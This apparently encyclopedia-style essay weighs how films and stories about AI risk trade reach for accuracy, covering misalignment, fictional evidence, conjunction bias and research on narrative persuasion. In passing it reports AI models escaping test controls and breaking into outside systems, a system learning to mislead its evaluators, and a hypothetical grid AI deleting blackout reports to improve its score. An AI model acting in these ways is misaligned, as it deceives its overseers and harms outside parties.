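# Dramatic storytelling about AI and the future: what it gains in reach and loses in accuracy

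## What dramatising an idea about AI means, and how to judge it

Dramatising an idea about artificial intelligence (AI) means turning it into a story with characters and a plot. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told stories about thinking machines for over a century, mostly to entertain. In the 2020s, people who worry about advanced AI, and some who hope for a great deal from it, began to commission and make such stories because they expected far more people to watch a film than read a technical paper. But making an idea fit a plot can change the idea.

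The worry that a capable AI could harm people through a goal nobody intended can be argued from an ordinary example. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, imagines someone telling a machine to get them to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told not to run anyone over, steal a car or cut through a playground. A machine without that background knowledge could do any of these things and still satisfy the instruction as worded. The gap between what the person said and what they wanted grows more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable and has more freedom to act.

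In *Terminator 2* the same general worry becomes Skynet, a military computer network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its frightened operators try to shut it down. Both versions leave people thinking that AI could be dangerous. But someone who knows only the film may well conclude that the danger starts when a machine becomes conscious and decides that humans are its enemy, neither of which is part of the argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economics paper, states that an AI takeover would require neither consciousness nor hostility, only a conflict between the machine's objectives and ours, for example over energy or computing power.

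### Misalignment and transformative AI

Misalignment, the technical name for the airport problem, means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

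Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably qualify if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology of that importance, or if it could do the jobs that most people held in 2016 at about the cost of employing them. It would not need humanlike consciousness, and it might outperform people in only a few fields. Some economists now use the term more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help.

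Misalignment and transformative impact don't imply each other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but not transformative. An AI that cured most diseases, exactly as its makers wished, could be transformative without being misaligned. A plot like Skynet's combines the two by giving the AI great power and bad intent in the same scene, while a hopeful story about AI has to separate them.

### The forms, and why people make them

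A feature film lasts about two hours and usually has a large budget, which gives investors a say in the plot. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, points out that studios approve new films based on past successes, which helps explain why the same few images of AI recur. A television series such as *Westworld* has many more hours, which leaves more room for slow change and for characters who disagree. A short online film lasts minutes, and its makers can release it free without a studio's approval.

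Some forms make claims about the real world. A documentary with a dramatic arc arranges real interviews around a personal question. Inverse reports that *The AI Doc*, for example, grew out of co-director Daniel Roher's fears when he learned he was going to be a father. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, written as a narrative but offered as a forecast. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. Unlike stories about Skynet, which audiences know are fiction, documentaries and forecasts are largely meant to be believed, so errors in them matter in a different way.

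Stories in any of these forms can be entertainment-first, meaning their makers chiefly want to entertain, or education-first, meaning someone commissions or makes them to inform or persuade. A story made to entertain can later be described as a warning. James Cameron made *The Terminator* as a science-fiction thriller, but *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026) quotes his recent remark about it: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

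### From *R.U.R.* to the 2020s

The Royal Society report traces stories about artificial servants to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god of smithing has intelligent attendants made of gold. The modern pattern, in which the servants rebel, owes much to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and to *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in January 1921. Čapek's factory makes cheap artificial workers, who eventually rebel and kill nearly all of humanity. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and had appeared in thirty languages by 1923.

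Čapek was unhappy with how critics understood *R.U.R.* He saw the play as partly a comedy, ending in faith that humanity would survive in another form, but many critics took it for a pessimistic update of *Frankenstein* or an attack on capitalism. The English version may have contributed to this, since it cut much of the last act and most of the closing speech.

Most fiction about AI dates from after 1955, when researchers coined the term. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a ship's computer kills astronauts while caught between conflicting orders. *The Terminator* (1984) is about a machine uprising, while *Her* (2013) is about a lonely man's love for his operating system. Stories also differ between countries. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction.

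Almost all of these were made mainly to entertain. Meanwhile, people who feared misalignment for technical reasons were writing prose for other specialists, as Yudkowsky (2008) did in a chapter for the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Deliberate efforts to turn that prose into drama mostly date from the 2020s. For its *Superintelligence Imagined* contest, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked artists for works about AI far more capable than humans. The brief listed published arguments for and against the danger, on the grounds that a work's audience might be sceptical. The institute gave a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000, and presented the winner, Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, in its October 2024 newsletter.

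*Writing Doom* is about the difficulty of dramatising AI. The writers of a television show have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would act as an antagonist. Much of the technical argument takes place in the writers' dialogue as they work on the script, so the film can explain the idea without portraying the AI as a character.

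Entertainment-first films continue to appear. In *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, Chow (2026) describes "a slew of movies about tech villains" in the period that produced *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI. Chow thinks these films could harm the tech industry's ambitions for AI or backfire on Hollywood.

### Reach, persuasion and fidelity

Asking whether any of these stories "worked" mixes up several questions. One is about reach, which is how many people see, read or hear a story, and who they are. Ten thousand legislators are a very different audience from ten thousand schoolchildren.

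Persuasion here means narrative persuasion, the change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that a story causes. People who choose to watch a film about dangerous AI may already have been worried about it, so researchers question viewers before and after, or compare them with similar people who saw something else. In the experiment *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people answered questions about AI before and after reading passages written to resemble public discussion of it. The questions included whether humans risk losing control over AI and whether it will replace human work. Describing AI in human terms, as storytellers constantly do, had only modest immediate effects. This suggests that a vivid style does not always change people's views, though a short passage may not have the same effect as a two-hour film.

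Fidelity is how much of the original idea the audience ends up understanding correctly. The word entered this debate through Vaughan's 2017 post *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Vaughan compares spreading an idea to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line until it becomes nonsense. Some channels distort ideas more than others, and the post judges a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how deeply it can treat them, whether people can give and receive feedback, and whether the setting encourages anyone to change their mind. A political row on Twitter fails all four tests, while a long private conversation does well.

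That is a judgement about channels, though, and a careful film can still leave its audience confused. The only way to know what people took away is to ask them. Fidelity is also separate from whether the idea is true. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the prospect of AI destroying humanity is a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. If Ball is right, a film could convey that prospect with perfect fidelity and still spread a falsehood.

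A story can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten million people see a big film about misalignment. One in ten becomes more worried about AI, and one in fifty of those understands that a misaligned system need not be hostile. The film has made a million people more worried, 20,000 for the reason its makers intended and 980,000 for some other reason. Now suppose 100,000 people watch a short online film. Again one in ten becomes more worried, but half of those understand that point. The short film has made 5,000 people more worried for the intended reason and 5,000 for another.

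Four times as many people understood the idea from the big film, but they were a very small share of its audience. Which film did better depends entirely on how one weighs the 980,000 people who saw the big film and didn't understand the idea.

### Is a distorted idea better than an unknown one?

People who favour dramatising see the 980,000 as at worst a tolerable by-product, because they think ideas that stay in papers change nothing. According to the Royal Society report, people's expectations of AI usually come from the applications they have used and from the prevailing stories about the future, and many British news outlets already illustrate discussions of AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. If specialists write only for journals, the outlets will go on using that picture. Such stories may affect policy too. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives of AI risk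 constrain what governments decide and do.

Readers also misunderstand ideas about AI when they are stated in plain prose. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the one-sentence definition of the term misunderstand it. Even a motivated expert can get stuck. Yudkowsky set out the case for dangerous AI as numbered statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he would deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the first statement so full of jargon that he could not tell whether there was anything to disagree with.

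An idea that reaches very few people can still have an effect. Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority in 2016, and Karnofsky attributed the underlying view largely to undocumented conversations, many of them with a handful of technical advisers. The few people who heard those conversations were deciding where a large funder's money went.

The opposing position is that a distorted idea may be worse than an unknown one. Someone who first meets a silly version of misalignment may not listen to a good explanation later. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* gives the example of "earning to give", the advice that some people can do most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The full argument filled a philosophy paper and a hundred-page thesis, but newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The headlines probably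 reached many times more readers than the paper did, and the post raises the concern that they made the idea better known without making it better liked. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* distinguishes awareness of an idea from inclination towards it, and recommends raising both together. The Centre became sceptical of using the mass media at all.

Many people in AI safety complain that *The Terminator* taught the public to treat the whole subject as science fiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes two sceptics who reason this way. They hold that a century of robot-takeover stories has conditioned people to fear AI, so the fear is no guide to the actual danger. Two speakers are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but they show how a famous film can become a reason to dismiss an argument that never depended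 on it.

Frightening stories can do other kinds of harm. The Royal Society report warns that false fears can produce bad regulation and draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased automated decisions. Shepherd, introducing a later short film, *Seat at the Table*, admits that AI stories, including *Writing Doom*, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. But fear can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that public dread of nuclear power had helped make the industry take safety seriously.

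Some misunderstandings do more harm than others, and the two camps could probably make most progress with each other by discussing which ones matter. A viewer who gets the dates wrong but would still back the same safety tests has lost little, while one who believes that danger requires a hostile machine will look for the wrong signs. In July 2026, as Rojas recounts, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test and broke into outside systems, including those of the company Hugging Face. After investigating, OpenAI named persistence as one contributing factor, since some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others tried riskier and riskier ways of finishing them. That explanation does not involve hatred of humans, so someone who pictures dangerous AI as Skynet could read it and feel reassured.

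## Deciding which parts of an idea a story can carry

A claim about the future of AI usually has several parts. It includes a mechanism, meaning how one thing would cause another, and may also include a probability, a date, a set of actors and something people could do. "An AI system could pursue a goal nobody intended" is only a mechanism. "There is a one in twenty chance that this causes a disaster by 2040 unless governments make companies test their systems" adds the other parts. Some of these parts would work better in a film than others.

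The part of an idea that best suits a plot is its mechanism, because a plot is also a chain of causes and effects. Viewers can watch someone give a machine a careless instruction and see what follows. But they see it happen only once and have to work out which features mattered. If the machine has red eyes and belongs to the army, some viewers will think the eyes or the army helped cause the outcome.

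A story can hardly convey probability. A disaster that the film-makers think has a one in fifty chance of happening looks the same on screen as one they think is nearly certain. A character can mention the odds, but the audience then sees the disaster happen. A film with two endings at least shows that things could go either way, though giving both endings equal length may suggest equal odds.

A story can show the order of events and how quickly they follow one another, but it has trouble showing that the same events might start twenty years later. It can follow only a handful of people closely, so it tends to reduce an industry of thousands to a founder and a worried engineer. It can show characters trying something and succeeding, but viewers never find out what would have happened otherwise, so a hero who shuts off the AI just in time makes that look like a workable plan.

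### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

More than half the time, when Yudkowsky raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered by mentioning the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains why this is a mistake. It starts by noting that a forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can spread the probability over several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody, unreadable at book length, whose hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black discus with 45%. Characters may not know what is coming, but the author can never write "I don't know", so a story shows only one future even if its author thinks many others are equally likely.

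A story combines several ideas about the future under one title. *The Matrix* includes the ideas that machines will become intelligent, that they will fight humans, that they will win and that they will keep people in capsules. Someone could easily accept one of these and reject the rest, but because they share a title, people ask a single yes-or-no question, whether the future will be like *The Matrix*.

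Yudkowsky thinks people who start with this question skip most of the evidence needed to single out one scenario. One bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely possibilities. He treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among 2^100 (the number is only illustrative). Narrowing these to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and picking one of the four would take just two more. People who begin by debating the film have taken the first 98 bits for granted and are arguing about the last two.

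Finally, people treat films they know are invented as if they were history. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. Yet when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose someone had built a very smart AI, they would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky has made the same mistake. Someone once argued that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, because a character with implants in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the character didn't exist.

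The evidence here is a handful of Yudkowsky's own conversations, which show that some people reason this way but not how many. More charitably, someone who raises the Terminator objection may be using the film as shorthand for a real argument, such as that a machine in charge of weapons might resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. Mentioning the film is then harmless, provided the conversation moves on to the argument. It becomes a problem when people bring in the rest of the film's story and begin discussing who would win the war.

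### Which futures make good stories

Writers tend to choose futures that make good stories. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people would overestimate the probability of these futures because they feel familiar. He called this good-story bias. In his example, humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it, may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but a film about it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He advised believing rather more in boring possibilities and rather less in dramatic ones.

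Bostrom offered good-story bias as a supposition and did not measure it. The correction for it is also easy to overapply. A good film about a future does not make that future less likely. The correction is only for gut feelings that came from films, so someone whose estimate rests on other evidence has nothing to correct. Bostrom thought the correction might even raise the estimated total probability of existential catastrophe, since people neglect the disasters that nobody films.

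For more specific distortions, Yudkowsky cites *Biases of Science Fiction*, a December 2006 post by the economist Robin Hanson. The post quotes John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer, on why good storytelling conflicts with accurate prediction. A technology that can do almost anything spoils the suspense. Readers get lost if too much has changed, so most fictional futures are recognisably the present with a few additions. The writer has to concentrate on a small group, although real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people. Characters also can't be much more intelligent than their author.

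That limit on intelligence is a problem for stories about superintelligent AI. A screenwriter would need to be about as clever as such a system to work out everything it would do. It is much easier to give the machine a weakness and let the heroes find it.

Fiction can still forecast some things better than experts do. The economics website Econlib quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel on a point that the economist Simon Kuznets used to make. Economists wrote in 1850, and again at the end of the century, that recent progress had been too great to continue. Kuznets said that anyone looking for accurate forecasts from the past would do best to read the science-fiction writers. His remark concerns how much would change and gives no reason to trust novelists about the details. But it suggests that someone who discounts every dramatic forecast may repeat the economists' mistake.

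### Eight steps and ten paths

Probability theory has a rule about details, the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so each detail a writer adds to a forecast either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

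The probability of a whole plot is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a story about an AI disaster has eight steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole plot has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A viewer who checks each step separately will find them all plausible, even though the plot is about five times as likely to fail somewhere as to come true. Even if every step were 95% likely, the whole plot would have only a 66% chance.

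But this doesn't tell us how likely the disaster is, because there may be other ways for it to happen. Suppose there are ten, each with a 2% chance, and no two can both occur. The total chance of disaster is then 20%, and a film about one of them shows a 2% event. If an expert proves that one impossible, the other nine still add up to about 18%. So a film can be almost certainly wrong about how a disaster would happen and still be right that there is a serious danger of one.

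But people who defend a film this way need a reason for the 2%, because inventing a tenth path is easy. The list would be just as long if each path had a 0.02% chance, and all ten together would then come to 0.2%.

### What detail does to people's estimates

People often break the conjunction rule when the extra details supply a cause. In a study the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

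Experts did the same when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and thinking about that link raises people's estimate for the pair.

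Adding a motive, as screenwriters routinely do, has a similar effect. In another of the experiments, 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer under police investigation, and ranked four things the police might conclude by how probable they were. One of the four was that he had killed an employee, and for half the students it included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. Students ranked the version with the motive as more probable, at 2.90 on average against 3.17 (1 being the most probable), although it excludes every other reason he might have had.

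Each person in these three experiments saw only one version, so nobody knowingly rated the longer story above the shorter one. The descriptions were also very short, and a two-hour film might have a larger or smaller effect. Still, since an extra clause misled professional forecasters, a whole plot probably would too.

Changing how the question is asked can make this mistake much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. Only 25% made this error when asked how many men out of 100, and 11% did in a group that also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

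Imagining several detailed futures can distort people's judgment, just as imagining one can. Scenario consultants sell the exercise to businesses as a treatment for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tried it on political experts, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, so each estimate would have had to be cut by more than a third to bring the total back to 100%.

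The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. The effect was worst among foxes, Tetlock's term for open-minded experts, when they judged scenarios in their own specialities. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, dismissed the odd scenarios and so avoided the error, although foxes are usually better forecasters. The same error can distort a forecast that adds up ten paths to an AI disaster, since describing each path vividly can easily raise its estimated probability from 2% to 5%.

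In a class that Edge published, Tetlock warned that people tend to judge a forecast by whether the story is interesting instead of whether it is accurate. But he also recommended imagining how the past might have gone differently, because this reminds people how little they knew at the time. Scenarios about the future may be safer if people check that their probabilities add up. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later programme that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a check that films don't require of their audiences. Collins counts the programme as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked.

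### How much survives retelling

A film-maker also has to think about what viewers will tell other people. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* raises the worry that ideas lose nuance as they spread, and Raemon's *You Get About Five Words* (2019) puts numbers on it. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every working day can communicate about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might read 200,000 words, a hundred people several blog posts, and a thousand people a single post. A message meant to coordinate thousands of people can be only about five words long.

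Readers objected to the numbers even though Raemon had warned at the top of the post that they were made up. One exchange in the comments concerned neo-Nazis, who have organised around a fourteen-word slogan. Daniel Filan asked why the limit should be five rather than ten, and whether it applied to hundreds of people or only to millions. In a follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026), Raemon guessed that the limit comes from working memory, which holds roughly five items. In reply to Filan, Raemon agreed that an item can be larger than a word.

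So there is little evidence for the number five. The broader claim, that qualifications disappear first, is more plausible. Raemon's example is "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone", which people shorten to "AI doom" when they want to fit it into a sentence of their own. The same discussion also describes a Catalan protest song that called for the overthrow of oppressors. Its Polish adaptation added a warning that people can use the language of liberation to oppress others in turn. Polish protesters adopted the song but largely skipped the warning, which frustrated its author. This is only one song, but it fits the claim because the warning qualified the song's main message.

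But the limit applies to what people repeat, and a story can hold far more. At Raemon's speaking rate of 100 words a minute, a two-hour film has room for 12,000 words, about a quarter of the book length Raemon assumes, plus everything it shows. A few words can also persuade people to seek out more, as a recommendation to read the Bible does. A slogan that leads a few viewers to the full argument may be more useful than one that tries to summarise it.

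Keeping an idea out of low-fidelity channels has drawbacks too. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* accepts that social media distort complicated ideas, but argues that staying away lets other people's versions fill the gap. Its author compares this to meeting someone who has heard a slightly wrong description of you from a mutual friend. The argument is based on the author's experience of political campaigning, not a measured comparison. It applies well to films, though, because studios will keep making films about AI whether or not anyone who understands misalignment helps to write them.

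### Learning from a story without treating it as evidence

One reply to Yudkowsky is that people can learn from fiction without using it as evidence, which the computer engineer Wei Dai called "fictional insight" in 2010. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) explains that a story can introduce people to a hypothesis or a way of thinking they had not considered. People gain from this only because they can't think of every possibility themselves.

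Wei Dai's idea is a partial answer to the argument about the 98 bits. If the hard part of thinking about the future is finding the possibilities that deserve attention, a story that supplies a good one is useful. Good-story bias is still a problem, because fiction supplies exciting possibilities much more often than dull ones. But a viewer can leave the cinema wondering whether a machine could follow an instruction and still do harm, and can look into that question without believing that anything like the film will happen.

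*Learning from counterfactuals* adds that people learn from their own reactions to imaginary events, and its author's reactions to fictional catastrophes still inform real decisions. This seems a reasonable way to learn about one's own priorities, because the reactions are real, but it doesn't help in judging how likely those catastrophes are.

A rough way to tell insight from fictional evidence is to change the story's details. If a film's lesson still makes sense when the story moves from an army base to a hospital, the audience has probably learned a mechanism. A lesson such as "humans would win" is fictional evidence, because it depends on what the writers decided.

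### Splitting one claim between the film and everything else

Suppose someone wants to dramatise the claim that an AI system running an essential service could cause a disaster by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, that there is a 5% chance of this in the next ten years, and that independent tests before installation would catch many such faults. The figures are invented.

In the film, a power company installs an AI system to prevent blackouts and scores it by the number of blackouts on record. The system finds that deleting a report improves its score as much as preventing a blackout does. One night an engineer drives home through a dark district where the control-room map shows every street lit.

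| Part of the claim | What the plot shows | What someone has to explain outside the film |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The system improves its score by deleting reports, without wishing anyone harm | The same fault could appear wherever a measurement stands in for a goal |
| Probability | Nothing, since the disaster simply happens | The 5% covers every path to such a disaster, and this plot has a far smaller chance |
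| Timing | The fault goes unnoticed for weeks | The year is arbitrary, and the estimate covers a decade |
| Actors | An engineer, a manager and a salesman | Regulators, rival companies and thousands of other staff would also matter |
| What people could do | The engineer compares the map with the street | Independent tests would catch many faults before installation, but not all of them |

The explanations could go in a closing caption, an interview or a discussion after the screening. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests giving the probability as a count, as in "in 95 out of 100 possible futures, no such disaster happens in the next ten years." The students surveyed were answering questions about heart attacks, so it would be worth testing the wording on a few viewers first.

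Most of the audience will never see the explanations, so it matters which scene they will describe to their friends. If the dark street is the climax, they might say "the AI hid the blackouts", which conveys the mechanism in five words. A producer might reasonably find this ending quiet and ask for one in which the system traps the engineer in the control room and cuts off the air. That would probably be more exciting, but the audience's summary would become "the AI killed the engineer", which leaves out the mechanism.

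## How many people a story reaches and how far it moves them

The producer who wants the engineer to die in the control room is probably guessing that more people will watch and that the film will affect them more strongly. Researchers know much more about how strongly a film affects viewers than about how many people it attracts, because their experiments rarely show who would have chosen to watch.

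### Why stories might persuade

People tend to resist messages that openly try to change their minds. A smoker who reads a list of reasons to quit may feel pushed and start thinking of counterarguments. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain how a story might avoid this. One way is transportation, which means being so absorbed in a story that its events hold more of your attention than your surroundings. Absorbed viewers may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, or may not want to spoil their fun by arguing. Feeling close to a character may have a similar effect, because people trust those they feel connected to.

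*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) adds two more explanations. Appealing characters who do well can serve as models for how viewers should behave. And people who avoid arguments they expect to dislike may still watch an entertaining film that contains one. The second explanation is about reach. A thriller about AI might persuade each viewer no better than a pamphlet would, but still change more minds because few people read the pamphlet.

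There is some evidence that people argue back less against stories than against other messages. Ratcliff and Sun, in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined nine experiments and found a modest reduction (a correlation of −0.13). The evidence that stories persuade through transportation, or absorption in the story, is weaker. Oschatz and Marker found that stories absorbed people more, but absorption accounted for less than a tenth of the stories' persuasive advantage immediately afterwards and no detectable part of it later. Few of their studies had measured transportation, so it may matter more than this suggests.

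People who argue less with a message are not always more persuaded by it. Three experiments in *Strategic Storytelling* suggest that putting facts into a story can strengthen or weaken their effect. One possible reason for the weaker effect is that people who stop looking for flaws in an argument also miss its strengths.

### What 77 experiments found

Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 randomised comparisons from 57 articles, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. The stories included feature films, television series, radio dramas and short videos. In 63 of the comparisons, one group saw or heard a story while the other got either nothing or something unrelated. Most experimenters asked about several things, so the comparisons produced 377 findings.

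The average effect of a story, compared with no message or an unrelated one, was 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If views follow a bell curve and half the people who haven't seen a film agree with its message, an effect of this size would mean that about 59% of those who have seen it agree.

That could swing a close vote, but most viewers would not switch sides. Rahmani and colleagues also note that experiments have rarely found that stories change people's broad values. Stories mostly change opinions on the specific issue in the plot, so a film about an AI running a power grid might change opinions about power grids more than opinions about AI in general.

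The averages were similar for beliefs (0.32), intentions (0.30) and attitudes (0.28), and a little lower for behaviour (0.21). Many people making films about AI would most like to know the effect on priorities, meaning how important viewers think an issue is, but only four studies measured it. Their average was 0.16, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46, so stories might have no effect on priorities.

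The effect seems to depend on where the experiment took place. The average was 0.32 in laboratories, 0.28 online and only 0.11 in the field, where conditions were closer to ordinary life. The interval for field experiments runs from −0.08 to 0.30. In the earlier example, the field average would raise 50% to about 54%, with a range of 47% to 62%. People in a laboratory watch because an experimenter has asked them to, while people at home may be cooking or looking at their phones. The field figure is therefore probably the better guide for an online video or a television series. A cinema audience has fewer distractions and may be more like people in a laboratory.

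The effects appear to last, but to shrink over time. The average effect was 0.27 immediately after the story and 0.20 when researchers waited at least a week, and in some cases up to two years. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two averages come mostly from different experiments. Almost all the studies that questioned people both soon after the story and much later found that the effect shrank, although some still detected it after more than a year.

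Entertainment-first and education-first stories had almost equal effects, at 0.24 and 0.23, but the comparison isn't fair. Researchers mostly tested education-first stories in the field and entertainment-first stories in laboratories, where effects tend to be larger. The two kinds also covered different subjects, since almost all the health stories were education-first and almost all the prejudice studies used existing entertainment. Education-first stories might do better in a direct test, so these figures don't show that helping a studio with its thriller would spread an organisation's idea as well as commissioning a drama.

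The overall average also warrants some caution. When researchers had made no clear prediction about which way a story would move people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change and ignored its direction, which can only raise the average. However, they found no sign that small studies reported larger effects, a pattern one would expect if researchers had been withholding unsuccessful results.

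The search covered work from 2009 to 2020, and about two-thirds of the papers concerned either prejudice or health. Those subjects differ from AI in ways that could matter. For example, viewers of a drama about cancer screening can respond by booking an appointment, but a drama about misalignment usually leaves them with no such obvious step to take.

### Stories against plain messages

The case for making a film depends on whether it works better than the likely alternative, not just better than nothing. That alternative is usually a lecture, an article or a documentary with the same content. Of the 77 comparisons, 14 tested stories against non-narrative messages of this kind. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories could be much more persuasive than plain messages or slightly less.

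The figure of 0.23 is also suspiciously large. It is about the same as the average advantage of a story over no message at all, so if both figures were right, plain messages would have almost no effect. The two averages come from different experiments, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison is a good reason to think the true advantage of a story over a plain message is smaller.

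If stories are no more persuasive than other messages, their main benefit is the size of their audience. The total change a message causes is roughly the number of people who receive it multiplied by the average change in each of them, so making a message 20% more persuasive achieves about as much as reaching 20% more people. Reaching more people is often easy, since one video can get a hundred times as many views as another, whereas making a message more persuasive may be very difficult.

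Rahmani and colleagues suggest this possibility, but their data can't confirm it. None of the experiments that compared stories with plain messages also let people decide whether to watch. Participants tended to enjoy the stories more. In one experiment, they found a drama about detecting cervical cancer more interesting than an instructional film on the same subject. But people who enjoy a film during an experiment might not choose it over other entertainment in their free time.

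Earlier reviews seem to disagree about how well stories work, partly because they compared stories with different things. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) compared them with control conditions, so it offers little evidence on whether a story persuades people better than good statistics. Oschatz and Marker reviewed 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages and questioned people immediately and again an average of two months later. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) compared stories with statistics in health campaigns.

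| Review | What stories were up against | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Nothing, or an unrelated message | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Braddock and Dillard | Control conditions | about 0.35 | about 0.39 | about 0.35 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | The same content without a story | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
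| Oschatz and Marker, immediate results | Non-narrative messages | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Zebregs and colleagues | Statistics | Statistics ahead | Statistics ahead | Stories ahead |

The numbers are in standard deviations, and those for Braddock and Dillard are conversions from correlations of 0.17 to 0.19.

When stories are compared with messages that have some content, none of these reviews shows that stories are clearly better at changing beliefs. Zebregs and colleagues think this is because beliefs and statistics both mainly involve reasoning, while intentions and stories involve feeling. Statistics on deaths from a cancer can change what someone believes, but a survivor's story may be more likely to make them want a test.

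The reviews disagree about attitudes. Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed them more than non-narrative messages did, while Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect than stories. This may be because Oschatz and Marker's non-narrative messages include brochures and teaching materials, which may be less persuasive than statistics. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), which examined 30 systematic reviews, fits this explanation. It found mixed evidence when stories were compared with statistics, but an advantage for stories over other kinds of control. The largest direct comparison, by Xu (2023), covers 65 tests of stories against statistics with 13,113 participants. The difference was close to zero (a correlation of 0.016), which suggests that any general advantage over statistics is tiny.

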